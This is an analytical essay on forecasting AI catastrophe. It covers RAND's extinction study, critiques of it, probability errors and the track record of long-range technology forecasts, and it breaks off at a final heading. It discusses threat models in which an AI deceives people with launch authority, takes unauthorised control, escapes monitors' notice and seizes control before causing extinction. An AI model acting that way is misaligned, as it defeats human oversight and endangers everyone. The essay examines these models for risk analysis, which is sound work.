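# Speculative Technologies and Physical Constraints in Catastrophe Forecasts

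## Turning a catastrophe scenario into claims that can be checked

Catastrophe scenarios are usually told as stories in which, for example, someone builds a machine, loses control of it, and everyone dies. A forecaster can't do much with such a story until someone breaks it into separate claims. The forecaster can start by naming the harm and how large it has to be to count, then list every capability the story needs, including ordinary ones such as electricity and spare parts. Each capability then needs a quantity, a date, and a label: demonstrated (somebody has done it at the scale required), extrapolated (somebody has done a smaller or easier version) or imagined (nobody has done anything like it).

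The harm needs to be defined more carefully than it usually is. Killing 90 percent of eight billion people would be the worst event in history, but it would leave 800 million alive. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would count as extinction only if it killed virtually everyone across all the environments people inhabit, left the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, and outpaced human attempts to understand the threat and respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a stricter definition that requires every member of the species to be dead, so a last generation that cannot have children does not yet count. It also defines two other endpoints. In irreversible civilizational collapse, people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable future. In permanent disempowerment, people may be numerous and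 even rich, but they have lost any influence over civilization's future and any realistic way to regain it. Evidence for one of these outcomes is often weak evidence for another, and much confusion comes from treating a case for collapse as a case for extinction.

Sceptical arguments need quantities too. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, lays out arguments as chains of steps. The steps in one are that runaway AI would have to commandeer vast planetary resources, that Earth does not have enough energy and material for that, and that a system that wrecks its surroundings kills itself. Nobody can check the second step without a number for "vast". Sunlight reaches Earth at about 170,000 terawatts, and humanity uses about 20. If runaway AI needs a hundred times humanity's present consumption, the energy supply does not rule it out, but if it needs ten thousand times,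 sunlight alone is not enough.

### RAND's test of three threats

The most thorough public attempt to apply something like this procedure to human extinction from AI is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation. Vermeer then explained the work to general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team's starting hypothesis was that no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, which a single counterexample could refute. They reasoned that people are too adaptable, too numerous and too dispersed. They considered only the complete extinction of the species, and asked whether an AI could cause it, leaving aside whether it would try.

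The team chose nuclear war, pathogens and climate change because people commonly regard these three as existential risks. In the report, climate change became malicious geoengineering, the deliberate heating of the planet. Warheads, populations and greenhouse gases can be counted, so for each threat the team could compare what the scenario requires with what exists.

The report found that existing nuclear arsenals fall clearly short of what extinction would require. Nine countries hold a little over 12,000 warheads. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of them, it could not target everyone directly or irradiate all the usable farmland, and burning the most fuel-dense places on Earth would still raise less ash than the impact that ended the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the routes to a launch that the report considered: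 a government puts AI into the decision chain, an AI deceives the people who hold authority, or an AI takes unauthorised control. For extinction these differences hardly matter, because every route draws on the same stockpile, and if that stockpile is too small, none of them can succeed. But this finding depends on the current number of warheads. The world held something like 70,000 in the mid-1980s, and no physical constraint prevents the number from rising again.

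A disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer puts the minimum needed for the species to recover at a few thousand. To leave only 4,000 survivors out of eight billion, a pandemic would have to spare just one person in two million. The team nonetheless judged a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, since they could not exclude near-total lethality from a deliberate attack. But some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to reach them afterwards to cause extinction. According to the report, as quoted by The Sociable, the team could not determine whether the scenario presents a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

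The geoengineering scenario led to the opposite conclusion. Ordinary warming from carbon dioxide would not cause human extinction, because people could move toward the poles. But much stronger greenhouse gases exist, and Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave no habitable refuge. The authors called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that they did not see clearly how AI would be instrumental in it. The scenario consists of the following claims, shown with quantities from Vermeer's article and the three labels from above.

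| What the scenario needs | Quantity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Gases far stronger than carbon dioxide that stay in the air | Hundreds to thousands of years | Demonstrated |
| Enough of them | A few hundred megatons | Extrapolated from existing industry |
| An AI that directs the manufacture | None given | Imagined at this scale |
| Monitors who fail to notice, or notice too late | None given | Imagined at this scale |
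| An AI that keeps running once society fails | None given | Imagined |

The rows that physics can settle support the scenario, and the remaining doubts are all about organisation and concealment. None of the rows has a date. The third and fifth need one because they are about AI and robotics, which change quickly, whereas the first will be the same in fifty years.

From the three cases, the team identified four capabilities that an AI would need: an objective of causing extinction, control over the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to survive without human maintainers. The team concluded that an AI lacking any of these would fail, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. Vermeer's summary is that killing everyone would be very hard but not impossible. That is fair, but it fits a little awkwardly with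 a hypothesis that the team thinks it may have falsified.

The study is uneven in how it treats speculative technologies, meaning devices or processes that somebody has described but nobody has built. It allows the AI to be as capable as the scenario requires, but treats other missing technology, such as generally capable robots, as a condition that somebody would have to meet. None of its tests involves a weapon that has yet to be built, and Vermeer mentions nanotechnology only as something that other people expect a superintelligence to use. Yet the hypothesis covered any tools "hypothetically at its disposal". One surviving scenario is enough to refute a claim that broad, but three failed scenarios would have fallen well short of establishing it. The study therefore provides evidence about three known threats but almost none about speculative technologies.

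### An AI that already has control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that raises public awareness of such risks, replied a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objected that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would use only three methods. Its main objection was that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later. People who seize power seldom do so by killing everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's nine million people, or roughly 0.01 percent. Once an AI has control, the Observatory argues, it can cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". A commenter on the post estimated that the AI would have billions of years to do so.

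Another commenter objected that this moves the goalposts. I don't think... 

that the complaint succeeds, because the endpoint has stayed where RAND put it. Vermeer's team claimed that no scenario can be described, and the slow elimination of a conquered population is a scenario. It also weakens two of RAND's obstacles. Isolated communities stop being a barrier if the AI can look for them at leisure, and an AI that cannot yet run without human maintainers can use human labour to build the machines that will replace them.

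The objection, however, shifts the burden of proof to the takeover. The Rotterdam figure leaves out the army that had crossed the Dutch border four days earlier, so it does not measure what it takes to gain control. The occupation also ended after five years, because powers outside the Netherlands were still fighting. An AI that controlled everybody would face no such outsiders, which helps the Observatory's case, but that control is the capability that then needs a quantity, a date and a status. A long timespan can help the AI, but it also gives it more time to lose control. With a 1 percent chance of losing control each year, it would have an even chance of losing it within about 69 years. The Observatory's own phrase also includes the condition "if desired", so its scenario still requires the extinction objective from RAND's list.

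Vermeer mentions forecasts that give AI a 0 to 10 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100. If an AI took permanent control in 2090 and the last human died in 2400, a forecast of extinction by 2100 would be false, even though the decisive event had happened by then. A forecaster who takes the Observatory's scenario seriously should therefore forecast permanent loss of control by a given date and treat later extinction as a separate claim. The Observatory concedes that its scenario is speculative and that calculation would do little to prove or disprove it. This is true of the scenario as a whole, but its parts are less speculative and calculation can do more to test them.

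### An analysis that declines to give a number

Sienicki and Sienicki work on those parts. Their analysis, dated October 2026, follows possible failures from an initiating event through its spread, the failure of intervention and the failure of recovery, and they insist that every arrow in such a chain needs its own evidence. They sort the evidence into observed mechanisms, plausible extrapolations and existential outcomes, which is close to the demonstrated, extrapolated and imagined labels. They give no probability of extinction. What they offer is an identity that any such probability must satisfy:

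P(E) = p_cat × (1 − Q_cat) + P(E without C)

Here E is any of the three permanent endpoints, C is a specified civilization-scale catastrophe, p_cat is the probability of C, and Q_cat is the probability of avoiding all three endpoints once C has happened. The last term covers futures that reach E without C, for example through a gradual and irreversible handover of decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p_cat is 2 percent, Q_cat is 95 percent and the last term is 0.3 percent. The catastrophe then contributes 0.1 percentage points to the probability of E, a third as much as the last term, so a forecast that considered only the catastrophe would miss most of the total.

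RAND also declined to give a probability, and Vermeer says that his team doubted the value of such estimates for policy. But RAND did reach verdicts, using physical quantities such as warheads and megatons, whereas Sienicki and Sienicki give almost none. They say their five dimensions of an autonomous threat (capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence) are not a checklist, since a single action might matter without prolonged operation. They also hold that catastrophe requires neither hostility nor intent, while RAND holds that extinction by its three methods does require intent. Much of this disagreement arises because they consider different endpoints. People could drift into permanent disempowerment, but manufacturing several hundred megatons of a gas in secret takes a plan.

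Declining to give a number is defensible when nobody has calibrated the inputs, but it leaves an official who has to divide money between pandemics and AI without a ranking. Several of the functions in the analysis are also placeholders without a specified form, so no observation could show them to be wrong. The list of narrower quantities that researchers could measure now is more useful: the probability that people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, that an intervention works given timely detection, and that essential services recover after a specified disruption. Drills and local incidents can provide evidence on all three, although Sienicki and Sienicki warn that recovery from a local incident is weak evidence about recovery from a global one.

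### How an "if" turns into a "then"

Labelling each claim guards against an error that the philosopher Alfred Nordmann described in *If and Then* (2007), a critique of nanotechnology ethics as people then practised it. The error is to start with a technology that might one day exist and conclude that its consequences demand attention today. For example, someone might argue that if we can one day link brains to machines, we must decide now who will have access. The reader starts to treat the possibility as a fact and debates the access rules. Nordmann thought this was harmful because ethical attention is scarce, and time spent on an imagined future is taken from technologies that laboratories are developing.

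The pattern seen with nanotechnology also appears in work on AI. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold, often unsubstantiated claims, including models of accelerating growth and speculative calculations of catastrophe. This is evidence of how people argue, but it does not show that their conclusions are false, since people can argue carelessly for a true conclusion.

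In *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008), Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann that if ethical debate avoided speculative scenarios, people would be unprepared for some that do happen. She also argued that how much attention a scenario deserves depends on what is at stake as well as how likely it is. In her view, thinking about unlikely scenarios can help people work out what they value, which they need to know before they can set priorities.

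Nordmann seems right about the inference and Roache about the allocation of effort, and a forecaster can accept both. If an "if" has a 1 percent chance of being true, a consequence certain to follow from it also has a 1 percent chance by that route, however vividly it is described. Whether that chance justifies a research programme depends on the size of the harm and on what the programme could change. Anything that depends on an imagined "if" is also imagined, and the status label exists to prevent the fault Nordmann identified, which is treating a 1 percent chance as a near certainty without saying so.

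### Errors with "and" and "or"

Once the claims are written down, the forecaster has to combine their probabilities. People predictably overestimate the chance that several events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) offered people bets on drawing coloured marbles. Most preferred a bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, which succeeds 48 percent of the time, to a bet on drawing red once from a bag that was half red. Most also preferred the single draw to a bet on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10 percent red, which succeeds 52 percent of the time.

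Detail makes the "and" error worse. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in the following year. A separate group judged the same break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, although two events together can never be likelier than one of them alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, and so the story improved while its probability fell. Catastrophe scenarios are full of added details of this kind, and each one should cost the scenario something. (How to turn the steps into a probability is a problem of its own, because the steps are rarely independent.)

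The "or" error is harder to catch because the missing items are not on the page. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, with some of the main branches removed. People's estimates for "all other problems" should have risen by the full probability of the missing branches, but they rose by much less. Someone who reads a list of three ways AI might kill everyone may likewise underestimate the probability of the ways not listed.

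A single step can also contain alternatives. RAND's requirement for the pathogen scenario, as The Sociable reports it, allows for either human help or robots, and robots become indispensable only when the human helpers are dead. The Observatory overlooks this when it objects that RAND makes the scenario depend on generally capable robots even though an AI could simply hire people. The extinction objective involves a larger alternative. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths that worry experts, one in which people lose control of a powerful AI and another in which people use one as a weapon. On the second path a human group supplies the objective, so the AI never has to form it. RAND also tested its methods one at a time, while acknowledging that a capable adversary might combine them, in which case each method would have to achieve less.

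A sceptic who lists ten necessary steps should ask how else somebody could accomplish each one. An advocate with a gripping story should ask what else has to be true for it to happen. Both should assign a probability above zero to routes that nobody has listed.

### When a chosen example fails

When a specific scenario is refuted, advocates of a general claim, such as that a sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone, often say the scenario was only an illustration. They argue that a superhuman planner would find a better plan than any human can name, so refuting the human's suggestion proves nothing. The Observatory argues similarly when it describes RAND as trying to look inside the mind of something vastly smarter than its authors. Critics reply that a claim is no longer about evidence if refuting its examples never weakens it. The dispute has come up over molecular machines, proposed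 devices that would build products by placing atoms or molecules one at a time. The pseudonymous physicist titotal has examined whether such machines are feasible.

Bayes' rule settles most of this, once both sides state how likely the example was to survive. Take a credence of 0.9 in the general claim. Suppose the chosen example would survive checking with probability 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. These numbers are illustrative. Failure then has probability 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.9 if it is false, and after a failure the credence becomes

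(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.45 / 0.54 ≈ 0.83

The credence should therefore fall, as the critic says, but not far, as the advocate says. If the example had survived, the credence would have risen to about 0.98. An advocate who says that the failure is not evidence against the general claim is implying that the example was equally likely to survive whether or not the claim is true. In that case, its survival would not have been evidence for the claim either, and the example should never have persuaded anyone.

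How far the credence drops depends mostly on how the advocate chose the example. If it was the best one found after years of searching, and would have survived with probability 0.9 had the general claim been true, its failure lowers the credence from 0.9 to 0.5. If it was an offhand remark in an interview, the drop might be a percentage point or two. RAND's nuclear result is closer to the offhand case, since few people who worry about AI based their worry on the existing stockpile, so it should lower their credence only slightly.

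Repeated failures add up only if they are independent. With the original numbers, a second independent failure lowers the credence to about 0.74 and a third to about 0.61. Ten designs that all fail on the same chemical step are much closer to one failure than to ten, so a critic who counts them as ten overstates the evidence against the scenario.

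## How well earlier generations foresaw later technology

A status label shows how far work on a technology has progressed, but not how often technologies at that stage eventually arrive. To estimate that, a forecaster needs a base rate, which is how often similar claims came true in the past. Forecasters can calculate one by collecting old forecasts that resemble the claim, waiting until they fall due, and dividing the number that came true by the total. The result depends on which forecasts they collect and what they count as coming true. Success rates for long-range technology forecasts range from about 3 percent to 89 percent.

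### Five attempts to keep score

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurologist, and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the century ended. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds rate each item from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had materialised) to 5 (a baffling one). Albright counted an item as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45 of the 100 were. The judges gave the best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers, and the worst to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and inexpensive missile defence.

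About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. Albright's explanation is that computers and communication were already becoming more capable and cheaper in 1967, so Kahn and Wiener only had to assume this would continue. There was no similar trend on which to base a forecast about hibernation.

Luke Muehlhauser (2016) argues in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. He was working for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how far ahead it could plan. The book's wording is somewhat ambiguous, but Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates behind the list. They described a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds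 between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 percent, so every item on the first list should have had a probability above 83 percent. Nobody polled other experts in 1967 about the same 100 items, so there is no baseline for judging whether 45 percent is a good score on hard questions or a poor score on easy ones.

Kott and Perconti (2018), of the US Army Research Laboratory, reported a much higher figure in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 statements about the year 2020 from five works, nearly all published in the 1990s: a magazine article, a think-tank report, an analyst's book, the writings of an Army planning project, and a novel. One statement was that armies would use a robotic ground vehicle as a scout. Ten senior Army scientists judged the statements, with four to ten of them judging each one. A statement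 counted as entirely true if anyone in the world had built and successfully tested the system, had offered it for sale, or was using it, even experimentally. The judges could also give partial credit.

The forecasts scored 0.76 on average. Those about gathering and processing information averaged 0.87, and those about physical effects such as weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Within these groups, forecasts about sensing averaged 0.95 and those about weapons aimed at visible targets averaged 0.50. If a score above one half counts as a success, 84 percent of the information forecasts and 63 percent of the physical ones succeeded. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3 or 4 times in 100.

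The study's figure of 0.76 is hard to apply to catastrophe forecasts for several reasons. Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague to judge, and they did not count technologies that arrived without anyone having predicted them, which they call a more profound limitation. The judges worked for the Army and gave their verdicts before 2020. Some of the forecasts extended work that was well under way. One was for a combat aircraft with tilting rotors, and the V-22 Osprey, a tilt-rotor transport, had first flown in 1989. Most importantly for catastrophe forecasts, the study excluded nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

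They contrast their result with that of *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. A ten-year forecast, for example, could be off by up to three years. About 38 or 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14 percent of longer ones did. The longer forecasts reached only about 20 years ahead, because the team removed more distant ones as outliers.

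Of the nine attributes that Fye and colleagues examined, only the forecasting method and the length of the forecast made a statistically significant difference. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods, such as extending a numerical trend, were best at predicting when. Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than the rest, but the data did not explain why. Carie Mullins, a member of the team, led a larger extension of the study for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and found 2,092 specific enough to assess, but verified only 1,055. Nobody knows whether the remaining forecasts, nearly half of those specific enough to assess, did as well as the verified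 ones.

In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky tried to avoid choosing people famous for having been right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are famous for their fiction, and in 2022 asked the research firm Arb to score the predictions in their non-fiction. Arb searched about a third of that non-fiction and scored each prediction as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. It also rated difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to base the prediction on). The table shows predictions made at least 30 years ahead, excluding the ambiguous ones. "Difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

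| Writer | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 right, 29 wrong | 11 right, 4 wrong | 10 right, 11 wrong |
| Clarke | 129 right, 148 wrong | 85 right, 82 wrong | 14 right, 10 wrong |
| Heinlein | 19 right, 41 wrong | 14 right, 20 wrong | 1 right, 16 wrong |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the surface. Heinlein did worst on the difficult predictions, and some of his successes were predictions such as the absence of time travel. Most of the three writers' predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Whether an undated prediction counts as late therefore depends partly on Arb's guess.

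Scores are far lower when each claim is graded exactly as written. In 2022, one reader graded the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists this way, and none of those with enough concrete predictions got above 10 percent. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 percent. The inventor Ray Kurzweil got 4 out of 59, or 7 percent, on a list that an associate of his had cited as showing 86 percent accuracy. For example, Kurzweil had predicted that by 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Book-sized computers existed, but the prediction failed because it joined all four sizes with "and". The grader worked alone and already knew the outcomes, so the grading may have been unfair as well as strict. The grader also chose the better predictors used for comparison from memory.

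### Why the scores disagree

Much of the spread comes from the scoring rules, which can give the same forecast a 0, a 1 or something in between. In 1972, for example, someone predicted that the carbon dioxide concentration in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level in 2000 was about 370, and it passed 380 roughly five years later. The forecast was wrong as written, but it was correct under the rule of Fye and colleagues, which allows a timing error of 30 percent of the 28-year forecast period, or just over eight years. A judge who could give partial credit would probably have called it mostly true.

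Kott and Perconti show the same effect with their own data. Their average score is 0.76, but 81 percent of the statements were judged at least half true. The share rises to 89 percent if a forecast only has to have pointed to research that had advanced and was still active. This measure may help people choose research projects, but it is close to useless for catastrophe forecasting because it counts forecasts of weapons that are still being researched and have not killed anyone.

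The way people combine judgements can matter as much as the judgements themselves. Volunteers rated 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2019. About 12 percent of the individual ratings were "true", but only 3 of the 105 predictions had an average rating that rounded to "true". Volunteers could skip predictions, so the 12 percent figure depends on which predictions got the most ratings. Similarly, keeping ambiguous cases in the total lowers Arb's figures for the three novelists, from 44 to 35 percent for Asimov, 47 to 40 percent for Clarke, and 32 to 28 percent for Heinlein.

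Vague forecasts are also hard to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, cites, for example, a 1964 forecast that by 2000 there would be "many menial robot services" and "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear how many services count as "many", or whether a chess program is a high-IQ machine, so a generous scorer will mark the forecast true and a strict one will mark it false. Excluding such forecasts is probably best, but the ones that remain then come from people who were willing to be specific, and who may be better informed than the average person writing a catastrophe scenario.

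Forecasts also vary enormously in difficulty, and a high hit rate can reflect easy questions. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all of his bets that someone has checked, mostly by betting against dramatic predictions. His record is good evidence that such predictions often fail, but it doesn't help identify which unusual technology to expect. To separate skill from easy questions, one needs to know how a naive guesser would have done. Muehlhauser found that such comparisons are rarely available for long-range forecasts, and he was not convinced by the random-guess models that Fye and colleagues used.

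A study of mental health care offers a rare case where forecasts can easily be compared with chance. In 1981 a panel predicted that nine scenarios would happen within 30 years and that nine others would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions, or 72 percent, were right. Tossing a coin for each scenario would do at least that well about one time in 20. The panel probably had some foresight, but its score is weaker evidence of that than it first appears.

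Muehlhauser concludes that past exercises teach little of value about long-range forecasting. He had commissioned a new study to get around this problem, Mullins's *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), which set out to verify at least 400 long-term forecasts, but he found its results difficult to learn from too. Forecasters had seldom stated how confident they were or had much reason to be accurate, and without randomised comparisons nobody could tell which method had caused a better score.

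Karnofsky is more optimistic. He thinks people repeatedly get 40 to 50 percent of their interesting predictions right, but state them with far too much confidence. He treats inaccuracy and overconfidence as separate faults, and considers a hit rate near one half enough to justify taking a forecast of radical change seriously. He adds that current forecasts about advanced AI involve far more work than three novelists put into their offhand predictions.

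Karnofsky is right that overconfidence and inaccuracy are different. If Kahn and Wiener had given every item a 45 percent chance, their list would have been well calibrated and still worth reading. The argument from effort is weaker. Thousands of hours of analysis can improve a forecast by improving its inputs, but a long model whose result depends on one guessed number is about as good as the guess. Muehlhauser's complaints apply mostly to absolute success rates. Comparisons within one study are safer, since the same judges applied the same rule to both groups. Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found that forecasts about information technology did better than forecasts about other technology, in samples that had little in common. That ordering is probably the most dependable result in the literature, though nobody has properly explained it.

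### Dangers that people imagined in advance

These samples contain few forecasts of catastrophe, so individual cases are worth examining. In each of the three below, someone described a danger well before anyone could have produced it.

H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. By then physicists knew that radioactive elements release energy, and the chemist Frederick Soddy had explained to the public how much energy atoms contain, but nobody knew how to release it on demand. In the novel, scientists solve that problem in 1933 and an atomic war takes place in 1956. Researchers actually discovered nuclear fission in late 1938, and the United States used two atomic bombs in 1945. Wells was 11 years too late on a forecast of 42 years, which the rule of Fye and colleagues would count as a success. He was wrong about how the weapon would work and what would follow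 from its use, since his bombs kept exploding for weeks and his war ended in a world government.

Wells's forecast may also have influenced the development it predicted. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the following year, when leading physicists still dismissed atomic power. Szilard later acknowledged the book's influence on him, but nobody can say how much difference it made.

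The mathematician John von Neumann expected people to gain control of the weather and climate. In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, he wrote that large-scale intervention would come within a few decades and could lead to new forms of warfare. One method he discussed was spreading dark material over polar ice so that the ice would absorb more sunlight and melt. He had better grounds than Wells, because American researchers had learned in 1946 to make clouds release ice crystals by seeding them, and he had helped to run the first weather forecasts on an electronic computer in 1950.

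From 1967 to 1972 the US military seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam to lengthen the rainy season and turn supply routes to mud, with disputed results. A separate American programme tried for two decades to weaken hurricanes. It ended in 1983, partly because researchers could not distinguish the effects of seeding from natural changes in storms. In 1977 governments agreed a treaty against hostile environmental modification. Seventy years after von Neumann's essay, nobody has used the climate as a weapon, but people have unintentionally warmed it by more than a degree. Von Neumann had mentioned that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already be having such an effect. RAND's scenario of malicious geoengineering is a later version of his worry, with stronger greenhouse gases in place of dark material.

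The third case is the cobalt bomb, a hydrogen bomb whose fallout would stay deadly for years. Szilard described it in a radio discussion in February 1950, before anyone had built a hydrogen bomb, to warn people that weapons capable of killing everyone were becoming possible. James Arnold, a chemist in Chicago, published an analysis of its feasibility the same year. He found nothing in physics that ruled it out, but it would take enormous quantities of material, and nobody could be sure that the fallout would spread evenly enough to leave no survivors. The first part of the forecast soon came true. The United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952, and fallout from another test in 1954 injured people more than a hundred kilometres away. But no country is known to have built a cobalt bomb.

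| Imagined danger | Known at the time | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs (Wells, 1914) | Atoms hold vast energy, with no known way to release it | War with atomic bombs in 1956 | Two bombs used in 1945, no general atomic war |
| Climate as a weapon (von Neumann, 1955) | Cloud seeding and early computer forecasts | Large-scale control within a few decades | Seeding in one war with disputed effect, no control of climate |
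| Cobalt bomb (Szilard and Arnold, 1950) | Fission bombs, and the principle of the hydrogen bomb | Humanity could become able to kill everyone with fallout | Hydrogen bombs within a few years, no known cobalt bomb |

Only Wells's weapon arrived as a weapon, but the three cases in this table don't establish a base rate of one in three. People remember them because a famous person was involved or because the danger became real, and have forgotten most of the death rays and doomsday gases that nobody ever built. The full list would presumably have a much lower success rate. A second bias makes the rate look too low, because nobody would be around to score a forecast of extinction that came true. Even a random sample of three would be tiny. If we start with no opinion about the true rate, one success in three trials leaves a 90 percent range of about 10 to 75 percent.

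The cases are more useful for explaining why two of the technologies never arrived. Governments wanted to control the weather and paid for attempts to do it, but they could not produce an effect large and reliable enough to use. The cobalt bomb seems not to have arrived because hardly anyone had a reason to want one, as a weapon that kills its owner's population along with the enemy's has little military value. A forecaster who considered only feasibility could not have foreseen this. AI scenarios raise the same question of motive, since much depends on whether some person or system would have the extinction objective from RAND's list.

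### Forecasts about AI that have fallen due

The dates set in some AI forecasts have now passed, and some of those forecasts predicted too much progress while others predicted too little. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a forecasting tournament for AI experts and for superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions. The experts gave a probability of 8.6 percent, and the superforecasters 2.3 percent, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on a newer panel is still substantially underestimating progress.

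*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, erred the other way. In it, AI systems take over most AI research within about two years, and one possible ending is catastrophe. Early in 2026, the authors graded their predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on the measurable quantities had run at roughly 65 percent of the forecast pace. If that pace held, a development the scenario places two years away would take about three.

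Neither result proves much on its own. People who grade their own scenario may be generous, although the authors did report a miss, and one year is a short test. The institute's finding is about benchmarks, the kind of information-technology claim that forecasters usually find easiest, and a model can do very well on a benchmark before it changes how anybody works. Still, the two errors fit an older finding by Fye and colleagues that forecasters were as likely to overestimate as to underestimate how long an event would take. That record doesn't support routinely moving every AI date later because "these things always take longer", or moving every date earlier because the experts were surprised in 2025.

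### Taking a number from the record

To apply these figures, a forecaster has to decide what the claim asserts. Suppose a scenario written in 2026 requires robots that can repair a power station without human help by 2046. This is a physical technology with a 20-year horizon, and it counts as extrapolated because robots already do easier repairs. If the scenario requires only one working system that has passed its tests, the nearest figure is Kott and Perconti's 65 percent for physical technologies. That is probably too high, since many of their forecasts came from people close to existing military programmes. Albright's figure for fields outside computing, less than half, also supports a lower estimate. A range of 30 to 65 percent seems a reasonable start.

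Those figures would not apply if the scenario needed such robots at most of the world's power stations. Building a working prototype is much easier than replacing a large part of an industry, and a scenario in which AI survives without human maintainers needs something closer to full replacement. The starting range should therefore be lower, though none of the studies measures by how much. Most catastrophe scenarios also combine information technology, such as an AI that writes a convincing plan, with physical technology, such as the factory that carries it out. A forecaster who applies the success rate of computing forecasts to both will be too confident about the factory.

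Forecast dates should have much wider ranges than people usually give them. With a margin of 30 percent, the forecast for 2046 becomes a window from 2040 to 2052, and the 14 percent result means that about one comparable forecast in seven came true inside such a window. The other six include events that never happened, so the result does not measure delay alone. TechCast, a long-running forecasting project, reported better results, with average errors of only one to three years at a ten-year horizon. However, it was forecasting when a technology would reach 30 percent adoption, and its own experts seem to have judged the results. At the other extreme, Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, 18 years later than his original forecast.

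For the power-station robots, a range of half to three times the forecast length would run from 2036 to 2086, with a separate probability that they never arrive. The exact multiples are a matter of judgement, but anyone who gives a range of a few years around a date two decades away should have to explain why this forecast is better than the others. A trend measured for years would be a good explanation, as it was for computing in 1967. An expert's confidence that the technology is possible wouldn't justify such a narrow range, because experts have been better at predicting whether a technology will arrive than when it will.

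Evidence is scarcest for technologies labeled "imagined". The closest thing to a sample is Arb's set of difficult predictions. The three novelists got 25 of these right and 37 wrong, a success rate of 40 percent, but Clarke's rate was 58 percent and Heinlein's was 6 percent. The combined rate is probably too high, because the scorers rated difficulty when they could already know the outcomes, and their description of the top rating included the word "prescient", which people seldom apply to a failed prediction. The set also includes some predictions about culture or economics rather than technology.

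A forecaster might start with a probability of about 5 to 40 percent that a single imagined technology will be developed, and lower if the scenario also depends on a particular date. Technologies that nobody has thought of also need some probability, because none of these studies counts them. Someone listing the dangers of the next 30 years in 1914 would have had to read H. G. Wells to include nuclear weapons. Because the starting range is so wide, an hour spent calculating whether a particular device is physically possible can change the estimate more than studying another hundred old forecasts.

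## Telling a law of nature from a limit that can be got round

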